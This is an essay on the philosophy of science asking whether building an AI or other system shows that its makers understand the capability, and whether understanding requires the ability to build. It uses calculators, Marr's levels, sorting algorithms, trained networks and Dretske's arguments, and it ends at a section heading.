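# Building and Understanding in AI and Neuroscience

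## Building, predicting, controlling and explaining

People can often make something work before they can explain why it works. This raises two questions in the philosophy of science, namely whether building a system that can do a task is enough to understand how the task is done, and whether understanding it requires being able to build such a system.

AI companies sell systems whose inner workings they cannot fully describe. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that outsiders are often alarmed to learn this, and he called the lack of understanding essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. That claim is doubtful, because medicine also relies on technology that is only partly understood. Neurologists treat Parkinson's disease with electrodes implanted deep in the brain, which relieve tremor, but researchers can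 explain only part of how they work.

Neuroscientists also disagree about what they are trying to achieve. *What does it mean to understand the brain?* (Cashin-Garbutt, 2022) collects answers from nine of them. Joe Paton's test is whether we can build a brain, though not necessarily an exact replica. Zahid Padamsey wants to predict how a brain will react from as few parameters as possible, and adds that a supercomputer simulating every atom of a brain would reproduce its activity without helping us understand it. Michele Basso would want to take the brain apart and get it working again. Ben Hayden cares about easing addiction and depression, and thinks that if treatments do that, it hardly matters whether anyone understands the brain.

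### Four people and a calculator

These answers mix up four achievements. Each concerns a capability, which is something a system can do, such as adding numbers or recognising faces, however it does it. Building means making a system that has the capability, predicting means saying in advance what the system will do, controlling means getting it to do what one wants, and explaining means saying how or why it does what it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) lists prediction, explanation and control among the primary goals of science. In a mature science they mostly come together, but a pocket calculator is a simple example of how someone can achieve some without the others.

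A bookkeeper who is good at mental arithmetic can predict that the calculator will show 85 for 47 + 38 before anyone presses a key. She knows which function it computes, but not whether it works in decimal or binary, and she cannot work out from arithmetic what it will do when a total has too many digits for the display.

A shopkeeper who is bad at sums can control the same calculator because he knows which keys produce a total, even though he can't predict what the total will be.

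The engineer who designed the adding circuit knows much more. Her circuit works in binary, one column at a time from the right. In each column, a few switches take in three bits, one from each number and one carried from the column before. They put out a sum bit, which is 1 if an odd number of the three are 1, and a new carry, which is 1 if at least two of them are. To add 3 and 1 (11 and 01 in binary), the first column gives 0 and carries 1, the second does the same, and the result is 100, which is 4. Unlike the bookkeeper and the shopkeeper, she can also say what would happen if someone changed the circuit. If someone cut the wire that takes the carry from the first column to the second, 3 + 1 would come out as 2, but 4 + 2, which needs no carry there, would still come out as 6. But she may know little about the physics of her transistors, and nothing about how people add in their heads.

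The last of the four also made something that adds, by training a neural network.

A neural network is a large calculation made up of many small steps, called units, arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs x₁ to xₙ by numbers called weights, adds up the products and a constant b, and applies a simple fixed function f, so its output is f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). One layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. The weights and constants determine what a network of a given layout computes. Nobody writes the weights. They start out random, and an automatic procedure called training adjusts them, along with the constants. For each example, the procedure measures the error E between the network's output and the right answer, works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower E, and shifts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, replacing w with w − η ∂E/∂w,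 where η is a small step size. It often repeats this millions of times. Large networks have billions of weights. A system that gets its weights this way is called a trained system.

The trainer chose the layout of the network, collected the practice sums and picked the training procedure. He can test the network on new sums, and if it gets nearly all of them right, he can predict fairly safely that it will get the next similar one right. But he cannot tell from these choices how the network adds. It may carry digits, as the engineer's circuit does, or it may estimate the rough size of the answer and work out the last digit separately. If someone sets one weight to zero, he has to run the network to find out what changes.

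According to Amodei, the developers of commercial AI systems are in much the same position. Ordinary software does what it does because a person programmed it to. With a trained system, developers choose the basic architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, and the mechanisms emerge from these, much as a gardener sets up a trellis but doesn't decide where each leaf goes. Amodei had a reason to stress this ignorance, since he was arguing for more research into how these systems work internally, but admitting it was also awkward for someone who sells them. He also gives an example of researchers controlling a model's behavior while most of its workings were still unexplained. Anthropic's researchers had mapped only a small fraction of one of their models when they found a pattern inside it associated with the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified the pattern, the model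 began to bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

### Marr's three levels

Cognitive scientists' standard vocabulary for what the trainer is missing comes from the vision researcher David Marr. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his 1982 book *Vision*, Marr used the example of a supermarket cash register to argue that one has to understand such a device at three levels.

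The top level, which Marr called the computational theory, covers what the device computes and why that is the right thing to compute. His example is a cash register, which adds rather than multiplies because of what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order in which the goods reach the cashier, or on whether they are split into two piles and paid for separately. Buying an item and returning it should leave the customer having spent nothing. Marr says it is a theorem that these conditions define addition. That is slightly too strong, since a register that rolled over to zero after 999 would also satisfy them, but the task still largely determines what the machine must compute, before we consider how the machine works.

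The middle level covers how the computation is done. It includes the representation, which is the scheme for writing the numbers, and the algorithm, which is the step-by-step procedure that works on them. Thirty-seven, for example, is 37 in decimal, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. The choice matters because each scheme makes some facts easy to see and others hard. Powers of ten are easy to recognize in decimal and powers of two in binary, but not the reverse. Multiplication is also much harder in Roman numerals than in either of the other two.

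The lowest level is the hardware. A child adding on paper and a cash register may follow the same algorithm on very different hardware. Marr's nicest example is a tic-tac-toe computer that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built from Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set. It ran a standard algorithm that cannot lose.

Marr held that the levels constrain one another only loosely. Different algorithms can compute the same function and different materials can run the same algorithm, which philosophers call multiple realizability. The bookkeeper knows the top level, or at least the "what" half of it. The engineer knows the middle level and enough of the other two to do her job. The trainer knows what he wants the network to compute, and he can print out every weight and name the chip it runs on, but he doesn't know the middle level. Addition is an easy case, because everyone agrees what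 the right answers are. For a system that answers questions in English, nobody has specified the right function nearly as precisely as the shoppers' rules specify addition.

Training does not account for all of this. Marr was writing about programs that people had written line by line, and he complained that for far too long his colleagues had treated a program that performed a task as a theory of the task. Often they could only find out whether a program would handle a new case by running it. In his own work with Tomaso Poggio, Marr published an algorithm in 1976 for matching up the images from the two eyes. Experiments on human vision then convinced them that the brain does not use it, and in 1979 they published a second algorithm that fitted the evidence better. Their computational theory stayed the same. They had understood the task and devised one way of doing it before they knew even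 roughly how the brain does it.

### Mechanistic explanation

The engineer's account of her circuit is a mechanistic explanation because it describes the system's parts, what each part does and how they are organised. Philosophers have defined mechanisms in many ways, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports broad acceptance of a minimal definition, in which a mechanism consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organised so as to be responsible for a phenomenon. A clock's ability to keep time depends on how its gears are arranged, whereas a sandpile weighs the same however its grains are heaped.

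Predicting something is not enough to explain it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses two old examples. A falling barometer allows one to predict a storm but does not explain it. One can calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow is not the reason the pole is that tall. The damaged calculator is another example. Someone who tried enough sums on it would notice that the answer is two short whenever both numbers are odd. That rule always predicts the calculator's answer correctly, but it does not explain the fault. The explanation is that only sums of two odd numbers need a carry out of the first column, and someone has cut the wire for that carry.

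Neuroscientists do not always use the words this way. Tarhan points out in *Predicting the Brain Doesn't Mean Understanding It* that many of them say a model "explains" brain data when it accounts statistically for the variation in the data, which any model with enough parameters can in principle do. Explaining data in this sense is a form of prediction. Tarhan uses the word "comprehension" only for reducing a system to principles simple enough to tell another person.

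The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science also distinguishes how a system acquired a capability from how it now exercises it. The trainer has a decent answer to the first question, which is that the network started with random weights and improved through many small corrections as it practiced sums. This explains the network's history, but not how it adds now. Similarly, a parent can know exactly how a child learned to add without knowing what goes on in the child's head during a sum.

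Not everyone accepts that explaining something always means describing its mechanism. Some philosophers defend purely mathematical explanations, and others explain a capability by what it is for. Marr's point about the shoppers is hard to restate as a fact about the cash register's parts. It seems best to accept that it explains why the register adds, but not how any particular register does so, since it applies to every working register.

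### Is understanding a feeling or a skill?

*Focusing on Scientific Understanding* (De Regt, Leonelli and Eigner, 2009) distinguishes explanation, which relates a theory to a phenomenon, from understanding, which always also involves a person who understands. An explanation can therefore exist without anyone understanding it, for example in a book that nobody reads.

Carl Hempel, whose account of explanation dominated the philosophy of science until the 1970s, took this as a reason to keep understanding out of the subject. He held that a good explanation is a valid argument that starts from at least one universal law and a statement of the circumstances, and concludes that the phenomenon had to occur. He left the question of whether a reader then feels enlightened to psychologists. He accepted the word "understanding" only for showing that a phenomenon is a special case of a general regularity,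 which places the understanding in the argument more than in the person. The flagpole is a problem for his account because the deduction of its height from its shadow is valid, yet the shadow doesn't explain the height.

His suspicion of the feeling has held up better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes his point that an answer can resolve someone's puzzlement and still be useless to science, and adds that conspiracy theories often do this. It also cites the psychologist Frank Keil, who says people often think they know how a helicopter gets its lift, or how the pedals drive a bicycle, when they are badly wrong.

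The philosopher Henk de Regt agrees that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, but he denies that the feeling is all there is to it. De Regt (2015) identifies understanding with skill in using a theory to predict how a system will behave. The theory has to be intelligible, which means that it has virtues that help scientists build models with it. De Regt and Dieks (2003), in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, had already argued that which theories are intelligible depends on context and changes over time. The nineteenth-century physicist Lord Kelvin, for instance, thought the test of understanding in physics was whether one could make a mechanical model of the subject, but after quantum theory this no longer worked as a general test.

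A review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* of de Regt's later book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, raises the worry that "context" alone then decides whether a theory is intelligible. But it credits him with a more definite test: a theory is intelligible to scientists who can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation. The engineer passes this test because she can say that the cut wire will spoil sums of the form "odd plus odd" without doing any of them. She passes even though she treats every wire as exactly 0 or exactly 1, which is false because real voltages drift. De Regt accepts this, because on his account the crucial condition is intelligibility, not truth. Other philosophers do not. Kareem Khalifa, for example, thinks the abilities involved are nothing special and come with the ordinary work of testing explanations and keeping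 the well-supported ones.

The two sides are closer than they sound on how to judge whether makers understand what they make. A person understands something when they grasp how or why it works well enough to explain it and to say what would happen if it were changed. Hempel was right to warn that a maker's sense of insight is no evidence that they understand. De Regt contributes the idea of testing understanding by setting tasks. The philosopher Michael Scriven, an early critic of Hempel, remarked that teachers do this in every examination.

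### Two claims about makers

The opening questions can now be stated as two claims. The sufficiency claim is that anyone who builds a system with a capability thereby understands that capability. The necessity claim is that understanding a capability requires being able to build a system that has it. Richard Feynman's maxim "What I cannot create, I do not understand" is the famous version of the necessity claim. Iris van Rooij and colleagues critically apply the name "makeism" to a view related to the sufficiency claim, that remaking cognition in machines is possible and is the way to explain it.

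A person can hold either claim without the other. Someone may think that builders always understand what they build, and also that an astronomer understands eclipses without being able to make one. Someone else may think that real understanding always brings the ability to build, but deny that the trainer understands what they trained. Paton's litmus test combines the two claims, since a litmus test is supposed to be informative whether the result is positive or negative. Padamsey's atom-by-atom simulation, if anyone could make it, would be a counterexample to the sufficiency claim but not to the necessity claim.

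Both claims are about the makers' understanding, which is separate from whether the machine understands anything. The engineer can understand her circuit whether or not it understands addition. If philosophers agreed that the trainer's network understood arithmetic, the trainer would still know no more about how the network does it.

The sufficiency claim also depends on how broadly "the capability" is defined. The engineer thoroughly understands one way of adding, so the claim is true but fairly modest if it means only that she understands her own circuit. If it means that she now understands how people add, she is in the same position as Marr and Poggio in 1976, who had an algorithm of their own but not yet the experiments on human vision.

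## Does building a system show that its makers understand the capability?

Written out as an argument, the sufficiency claim needs three premises:

1. The system has the capability.
2. It achieves it in the way that needs explaining.
3. Its makers grasp that way.

If all three premises are true, the makers understand the capability. They are true of the engineer with the adding circuit, as long as she wants to explain her own way of adding. But the claim is that she understands the circuit because she built it. A factory worker who solders the same circuit from her drawings has also built it, perhaps without knowing what a carry is. So the fact that the makers built the system has to be a reason to believe the premises, and it is not enough that the premises are true of some makers.

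### What a passed test shows

A system's makers don't even know that it has the capability until someone tests it. Suppose the trainer has his network add 1,000 random pairs of six-digit numbers that it wasn't trained on, and it gets every sum right. He can then be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about three in a thousand sums of this kind, so it seems able to add.

But 999,999 + 1 needs a carry that starts in the last column and passes through the other five. A carry starts in the last column for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of digits. It then passes through any column where the two digits add up to exactly 9, as 10 of the 100 pairs do. The chance that a random sum needs a carry to pass through all five is 0.45 × 0.1⁵, or about 4.5 in a million. The test almost certainly contained no such sum, so a network that gets all of them wrong would probably have passed.

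Any finite set of observations fits infinitely many functions, a point van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make about theories of the mind in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. For example, a cash register that rolls over to zero after 999 gives the same total as addition on every bill below 1,000.

This matters more for the capabilities that psychologists study, such as reasoning and language, because people use them in an open-ended range of situations and an experiment samples only a few. Van Rooij and Baggio (2021), in *Theory Before the Test*, had warned that psychologists who concentrate on experimental effects may lose sight of the capacities they are meant to explain. Van Rooij and colleagues go further and say that anyone who thinks their AI is very human-like is not testing it critically enough. This can't be right as a general rule for reading test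 results, because no result could then count in a system's favour. They base the rule on a theorem about how hard it is to learn human behaviour from data, so it depends on whether they interpret that theorem correctly.

It seems better to judge a test by which failures it would have caught. The trainer would learn more from a hundred sums chosen because they need long carries than from another thousand random ones. Once a system passes enough tests of this kind, it is reasonable to accept that it can do what its makers claim. For narrow tasks, premise 1 is usually the easiest of the three to establish, but establishing it still requires testing.

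### Two ways to sort eight cards

Even a system that never makes a mistake may not work in the way that needs explaining, because different processes can produce the same capability. This is called multiple realizability. Van Rooij and colleagues illustrate it with sorting, an example from van Rooij and Baggio. Suppose someone has to put eight numbered cards in order.

One method, insertion sort, resembles the way many people arrange a hand of cards. The sorter takes one card at a time and compares it with the cards already in order, starting from the highest, until he finds a lower one or runs out. He inserts the new card at that point. The second card needs at most one comparison, the third at most two, and so on up to seven for the eighth, so sorting eight cards takes at most 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 = 28 comparisons.

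Another method, merge sort, splits the eight cards into four pairs and orders each pair. It then combines the pairs into two ordered groups of four, and those into the final eight. To combine two groups, the sorter compares the lowest remaining card in each, takes the lower one, and repeats this until one group runs out. Ordering the four pairs takes 4 comparisons. Combining pairs into fours takes at most 3 comparisons each time, or 6 in all, and combining the two fours takes at most 7, so the total is at most 17.

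| Comparisons needed for eight cards | Insertion sort | Merge sort |
|---|---|---|
| Cards already in order | 7 | 12 |
| Cards in reverse order | 28 | 12 |
| Worst case | 28 | 17 |

Both methods always produce the same final row of cards, so the result doesn't show which one a machine used. Timing the machine can help. If comparing cards takes up most of the time, insertion sort takes four times as long when the cards start in reverse order as when they are already in order, while merge sort takes equally long in both cases. These ratios don't depend on the machine's speed.

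Psychologists have used timing in the same way on people. In *A Chronometric Analysis of Simple Addition*, Guy Groen and John Parkman (1972) timed first-graders on small sums and found that the time they took depended mainly on the smaller of the two numbers. This would be expected if children count up from the larger number, solving 3 + 5 by starting at five and counting three more. The engineer's circuit gives the same answers, but there is no reason to expect its timing to show this pattern.

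Timing rules out some methods but seldom leaves only one. Suppose the sorter uses a form of insertion sort, comparing each new card with the middle card of those already in order, then with the middle card of the half where it belongs, and so on. For eight cards this takes at most 17 comparisons, the same as merge sort, so the worst case alone would not distinguish the two. The same method can also run on different hardware, and Van Rooij and colleagues give computers, brains, water pipes and groups of people as examples. They count the candidate explanations of a behaviour as the number of possible algorithms times the number of possible physical realisations.

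The philosopher Carl Craver makes the same point about explanation in *When mechanistic models explain* (2006), using the Tinkertoy computer that plays tic-tac-toe, which Marr also used. The machine can match a competent human player, but Craver observes that nobody thinks a blueprint of it would explain how people play. He also mentions a pair of sticks marked with logarithmic scales, essentially a slide rule. It multiplies by adding lengths, since log(ab) = log a + log b, but most people do not multiply that way. Craver distinguishes a "how-possibly" model, which describes parts that could produce the behaviour, from a "how-actually" model, which describes the parts that do. Building a working machine shows at most that one mechanism is possible.

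In Craver's main case, the makers said this themselves. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the action potential, the electrical pulse that travels along a nerve cell, based on measurements of a giant nerve fibre in the squid. Scientists can use these equations to derive many electrical features of many kinds of nerve cell. But Hodgkin and Huxley insisted that they had not explained the action potential, because they did not know the mechanism behind it. Later researchers discovered its details.

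Premise 2 is therefore a claim about both the system somebody built and the system somebody wants to explain. To explain how people do something, the makers need evidence about people.

### Makeism

Van Rooij and colleagues think that cognitive scientists often ignore this, and they call the resulting view makeism. It involves three claims: (a) that cognition can be built, (b) that building it is sufficient for being able to explain it, and (c) that building it is necessary for explaining it. They regard (a) as an assumption behind the other two, because without it makeism would not be a promising way to do science. They write that "all makeists think that building cognition is sufficient for being able to explain it", but only some makeists also accept (c).

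*Modern Alchemy*, a later paper by Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij (2025), defines makeism more loosely. It describes makeism as taking all this to follow from computationalism, the view that cognition is a form of computation or that scientists can understand it as one. But it links the parts with "and/or", so someone who held only the necessity claim could count as a makeist. Both papers argue that people infer too much from computationalism, but neither attacks computationalism itself.

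Their examples show that others have expressed this view. The philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote in 1995 that one could see AI as an attempt to prove, through building, that one has figured out how the human mechanism works. In the 1970s Wendy Lehnert recommended writing programs that answer questions as a way to study how people answer them. Van Rooij and colleagues read her as encouraging makeism, but acknowledge that this is their interpretation. They also accept much of what she said. When a program fails in an interesting way, its author may discover a problem she had overlooked in her theory. A simulation that works can show that a proposed mechanism could produce the behaviour. Both are advantages of building, though they fall short of (b).

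Van Rooij and colleagues have two main objections to makeism. The first is that (a) is false in practice, because no feasible procedure can learn human-like behaviour from data. They claim to have proved this. The second is that makeists mistake a model for the thing it models, and draw conclusions about real brains directly from what happens in a simulation. Van Rooij and colleagues make this charge against people who treat AI systems as models of human thinking and people who use AI systems to replace participants in psychological experiments.

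The two objections appear again in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (van Rooij and Guest, 2026), a short article for psychologists. It describes makeism as a confusion between the theoretical possibility of explaining human cognition computationally and the practical feasibility of remaking it, which emphasizes (a). But the article also argues that AI systems are not theories, which is an objection to (b). In Radboud University's announcement of the article, *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, Guest compares AI systems with tide tables. People used these to predict high and low water long before they knew what caused the tides. Her comparison would still hold if (a) were true and engineers could build a machine that behaved just like a person.

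The charge of confusing map and territory is harder to assess, because an artificial system can be more than a map. A map of a river contains no water, but a calculator really does add, as does a child with a pencil. If we define a capability by what a system achieves, a machine that has the capability is another piece of territory. The mistake is to assume that the machine and the person are alike inside, for example by studying the calculator's circuit and concluding that the child's head must contain something similar. Multiple realizability makes that inference unsafe. The charge is therefore fair against someone who assumes premise 2, but not against someone who says only that the machine can do the same thing as the person.

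### Porcelain and mainframes

Guest and colleagues try to identify exactly which inferences are mistaken. They start from reverse engineering, which means studying a finished product to work out how to make it, and compare two historical cases.

The first example is porcelain. Large quantities of Chinese porcelain began to reach Europe in the sixteenth century, but European potters could not make true porcelain until 1708. Guest and colleagues describe the potters' task formally. The potters have to choose ingredients I′ from a set of possible ingredients I, and a method m from a class of possible methods M, so that the product m(I′) has every property of porcelain on a list T. These properties include being white and letting light through. The more of them the product has, the more confident the potter can be that he has found the recipe.

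The second case is the IBM System/360, a family of mainframe computers that came onto the market in 1965. The Soviet Union and its allies wanted machines that could run IBM's software, and produced the first of them in 1971. Here the reverse engineers had a set of electronic elements E, a class of possible designs D and a target computer t. They had to build a computer c, with a design from D and elements from E, such that every program P that runs on t also runs on c and, for every input i, the outputs are the same:

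c(P, i) = t(P, i)

This definition leaves the machine's internal design to the engineers, who made their own choices. One model, the ES-1040, could fetch instructions ahead of time and keep up to six of them in a queue, and it had a faster memory arrangement. No single IBM model had all of these features. The American company RCA also made computers that accepted the same basic instructions as IBM's, and advertised that they were quite different internally.

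These engineers are a good test of the sufficiency claim. They reproduced the System/360's ability to run System/360 programs. They no doubt understood their own circuits, and they knew in detail what IBM's instructions were supposed to do. But building working machines did not show that they knew how IBM's circuits carried out those instructions. They also had a good deal of help from licences and industrial espionage, while neuroscientists have no designer's documents for the brain to consult.

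Guest and colleagues argue that many neuroscientists apply the reasoning that suits porcelain to something they call a computer. These researchers train a network to do a task, compare its inner activity with brain recordings, and treat a strong correlation as evidence that the two work alike. Guest and colleagues argue that such correlations are irrelevant and misleading for computers. Two identical laptops can show completely different things on their screens, while a laptop and a Raspberry Pi, a small computer on a single circuit board, can play the same video with different hardware. They conclude that someone who thinks the mind is a computer cannot consistently look for structural similarity between a model and the brain.

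They are right that a correlation does not establish a common mechanism, but the sorting example suggests that measurements of a computer's inner workings are still relevant. Insertion sort and merge sort compute the same function, but a machine's timing provides evidence about which one it uses. An engineer could likewise have timed an ES-1040 on chosen sequences of instructions to find out whether it fetched them in advance. Infinitely many mechanisms may be able to do a job, but evidence can still rule out most of the plausible ones. In their 2024 paper, van Rooij and colleagues themselves say that researchers can evaluate rival theories even though the data are never enough to single one out. A neuroscientist can consistently ask both what the brain computes and how it does so. Marr asked both questions about vision, and the experiments on people made him change only his answer to the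 second.

The contrast with substances is also less sharp than it looks. Josiah Spode's bone china, from 1794, is white and translucent like Chinese porcelain, but its recipe differs and includes ash from cattle bones. A potter, too, has to choose measurements that would reveal the difference.

### Do harder tasks leave fewer solutions?

Supporters of building have a better reply than makeism in Herbert Simon's distinction between two goals for AI. Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1983 that one goal was to get computers to do smart things so that people don't have to. The other, as van Rooij and colleagues quote him, was to use computers to simulate human beings, "so that we can find out how humans work". A chess program that beats everyone achieves the first goal however it chooses its moves, but to achieve the second, a program has to resemble people in more than its results.

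Simon and Allen Newell tried to provide this evidence in the early 1960s by comparing the steps of their General Problem Solver, a program that worked on logic problems among other things, with what a student said aloud while working on such problems. This kind of comparison can support premise 2 because it tests the program's steps as well as its answers. What people say aloud is an imperfect guide to their thinking, but it is evidence about people. Newell and Simon had written the rules themselves, so they also had good grounds for premise 3. In practice they defended a more modest claim than the sufficiency claim, since they relied on building a program and then checking it against people.

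Rosa Cao, a philosopher, and Daniel Yamins, a neuroscientist who builds trained networks, give the strongest defence of premise 2 for such networks. In the second part of *Explanatory Models in Neuroscience* (2024), they propose the contravariance principle, that an easy goal has many possible solutions and a hard goal has far fewer. Tic-tac-toe is so easy that a machine made of construction toys can play it perfectly. Recognising a dog from any angle, in any light and half hidden behind a sofa is much harder. Cao and Yamins argue that if a network and a brain can both do it, the difficulty of the task limits how different their mechanisms can be. The network's success would then be evidence about the brain.

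Sorting shows why this is plausible. Suppose a machine that makes a billion comparisons a second must be able to sort any million cards within one second. Insertion sort could need about 500 billion comparisons, which would take more than eight minutes. Merge sort needs at most about 19 million, which takes a fiftieth of a second. The harder task rules out insertion sort, which works well enough for eight cards. Craver accepts something similar when he says that a more detailed description of a phenomenon leaves fewer models that fit it.

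The example also shows two limits of the principle. First, several methods besides merge sort can sort a million cards in a second, so even the harder task doesn't leave only one solution. Second, the time limit ruled out insertion sort, but a network in a data centre and a brain have different limits on speed, energy and memory, so a solution that is impractical for one may work for the other. Cao and Yamins's argument is therefore strongest where the network and the brain face similar constraints as well as the same task.

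If they are right, separately trained networks should also become more alike as they become more capable. Minyoung Huh and colleagues (2024) report evidence of this in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They compared 78 image networks by checking whether two networks represented the same images as similar to one another. Networks that performed well on many tasks were more alike than weaker ones. They then compared image networks with language models, using captioned pictures, and found that language models that were better at predicting text were also more like the image networks. But the similarity between the two kinds of model reached only about 0.16 on a scale that goes up to 1, and they left open whether the remaining gap is mostly noise or a real difference.

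Studies of small networks give more mixed results. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, so that ten plus four is two. Each network learned one of two methods, depending on details of its layout and training. Both methods represent the numbers as points on a circle. In the first, the network adds the two angles, like turning the hand of a clock. In the second, it takes the midpoint between the two points and gets the answer from the midpoint's direction. This doesn't work when the points are opposite each other, because their midpoint is the centre of the circle and has no direction, so the network has to use several circles at once.

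Gavin McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, replied that both methods are versions of one more abstract algorithm. They may be right, but then whether the networks converge depends partly on how abstractly one describes them. Insertion sort and merge sort, for example, are the same method if one describes both as comparing and moving cards.

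Akarsh Kumar and colleagues (2025) give a more striking example of divergence in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. They studied networks that each draw a single picture. Some came from a website where people bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers then used ordinary training to produce other networks that drew nearly identical pictures. The two kinds of network were very different inside, which nobody could have discovered from the pictures alone. In the bred network that drew a skull, changing a single weight could open or close the mouth. Comparable changes to the trained version tended to distort the skull in ways that made little sense.

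Cao and Yamins could reasonably answer that drawing one picture and adding on a clock are easy tasks, which should have many solutions, so these small cases do not refute them. But the evidence in their favour is also hard to interpret. Large networks tend to have similar layouts, and developers train them by similar procedures on overlapping collections of pictures and text. These similarities might explain why the networks agree, even if the task allowed very different solutions. Huh and colleagues measured which inputs the networks treat as similar. In Marr's terms, this is evidence about representation, and only weak evidence about the algorithm. For example, two machines can both write numbers in binary and still sort them by different methods.

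When two systems succeed at the same hard and varied task, there is some reason to expect that they represent their inputs in related ways, especially if they learned under similar constraints. Their success is much weaker evidence that they go through the same steps. A successful vision network is therefore a better candidate for explaining human vision than the Tinkertoy machine is for explaining human tic-tac-toe, but researchers still have to test the network against people.

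Premise 3 would remain a problem even if networks and brains worked in exactly the same way, because people can train a network without understanding how it works. Suppose the trainer's network added exactly as children do. He would have a working example of the method he wanted to explain, but he would still have to find out what the method was.

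## Must one be able to build a thing to understand it?

The necessity claim concerns people who, unlike the trainer, seem able to explain a capability but could not build a system that has it.

### From Vico to Granger

The Neapolitan philosopher Giambattista Vico gave an early version of this idea in 1710. He held that the Romans used *verum* (the true) and *factum* (what someone has made) interchangeably, and concluded that people can know the truth about what they make. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Giambattista Vico*, this challenged the followers of Descartes, who trusted ideas about nature and thought human culture too uncertain to be a science. Vico reasoned that only God can know nature, because God made it, but that people can understand laws and governments because they made them.

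Vico treated the true and the made as interchangeable, which committed him to the claims that making a thing is both necessary and sufficient for knowing it. He needed the necessity claim to deny physicists knowledge of nature, and the sufficiency claim to promise historians knowledge of society. His own account of history counts against the sufficiency claim. He thought that legislators who pass useful laws unknowingly do the work of divine providence, so they make institutions without understanding what they are for. It is also unclear how strictly he meant that people cannot know nature. Daboin points out in *Vico on the Meaning and Nature of Scientific Cognition* that Vico intended his 1710 treatise to serve experimental physics.

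The physicist Richard Feynman left the line "What I cannot create, I do not understand" on his last blackboard at Caltech before he died in 1988. Scientific American's *Feynman on Biology* describes it as the Feynman quotation that synthetic biologists, who engineer living things, use most. They take it as a reason to make things. But Feynman was a theorist, and the same blackboard also said "Know how to solve every problem that has been solved" (photographed in Colosimo, 2012), so he was probably talking about working results out for oneself. For example, a student can look up the formula 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2, or she can derive it by writing the sum forwards, writing it backwards underneath, and noticing that each of the n columns adds up to n + 1. If she can derive it, she knows why it holds and can adapt it to a sum that goes up in threes, and she has created the result in Feynman's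 sense without building anything.

The philosopher Fred Dretske believed the necessity claim but could not word it in a way that made it true. In his 1994 essay *If You Can't Make One, You Don't Know How It Works* (Dretske, 2000), he admits that someone can understand a thing and be unable to make it, because the materials are missing or too expensive, or because the police won't allow it. He also rejects the sufficiency claim. His son once assembled a television from a kit by following the manual, but still had no idea how television worked. For Dretske, understanding a thing requires knowing how to put it together.

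Dretske's real subject is the mind. *Robot Intentionality III*, a set of course notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, quotes his main argument. To understand thought, one needs a recipe for assembling a thinker out of parts one already understands, none of which can think. A recipe for candy, similarly, can't list candy as an ingredient. This rules out theories on which a machine has thoughts because somebody interprets it as having them, since the interpreter's thoughts are then one of the ingredients. According to the notes, Dretske's own recipe starts with things like a compass, which indicates north without having a mind.

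In *How Brains Are Built*, the neuroscientist Richard Granger (2017) applies the necessity claim to the brain. He argues that when we fully understand a phenomenon, we can specify its causes and effects so completely that we could simulate it "with all its internal mechanisms intact". He says this level of understanding is rare, which allows for people who partly understand something but can't simulate it. His example of progress, the artificial kidney, doesn't meet this standard. It does enough of a kidney's job to keep patients alive, but by a different mechanism. A dialysis machine lets waste diffuse out of the blood through a membrane, whereas a kidney pushes a large amount of fluid out of the blood and takes most of it back.

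Granger also suggests that engineers may not be able to match people at recognising speech until they understand how the brain does it. This is a separate claim. If building a thing requires understanding it, then everyone who has built it understands it, which is the sufficiency claim. Engineers have since trained systems that recognise speech very well without first working out how the brain does it.

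Dretske's title and Granger's definition support the inference that someone who understands a thing can build it, but not the reverse. Similarly, anyone fluent in Finnish can say "good morning" in Finnish, but so can many tourists who aren't fluent. Chirimuuta (2013), in *Extending, Changing, and Explaining the Brain*, makes this point about Dretske and says that practical mastery is certainly not sufficient for theoretical insight.

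### Nobody can build a star

Taken literally, the claim that one must be able to build a thing to understand it is false, because astronomers understand stars but cannot gather the roughly 10²⁹ kilograms of hydrogen needed to build one. Gravity squeezes a ball of gas until hydrogen nuclei in its core fuse into helium. The fusion releases heat, and the pressure of the hot gas holds up the layers above. Astronomers can also predict how a star's lifetime depends on its mass. Its supply of fuel is roughly proportional to its mass M, but its brightness, the rate at which it uses the fuel, grows roughly as M³·⁵. Its lifetime is therefore proportional to M/M³·⁵, or M⁻²·⁵. A star with ten times the Sun's mass should last about 1/316 as long, some 30 million years instead of ten billion. Astronomers can check this in clusters of stars that formed together, where the heaviest stars burn out first.

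This does not refute Dretske's version, since astronomers do know a recipe for a star, which is to put enough hydrogen in one place and let gravity compress it. But someone could follow that recipe without having heard of fusion, just as the trainer followed his without finding out how his network adds. Conversely, doctors knew how the heart pumps blood long before anyone could say how an embryo grows a heart. So a recipe, in the sense of a production method, is neither sufficient nor necessary for understanding. Dretske needs the blueprint he also mentions, which shows how the parts work together. His claim is then true of mechanisms, but it does little more than define mechanistic explanation, and it no longer involves the ability to build.

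### What a simulation has to get right

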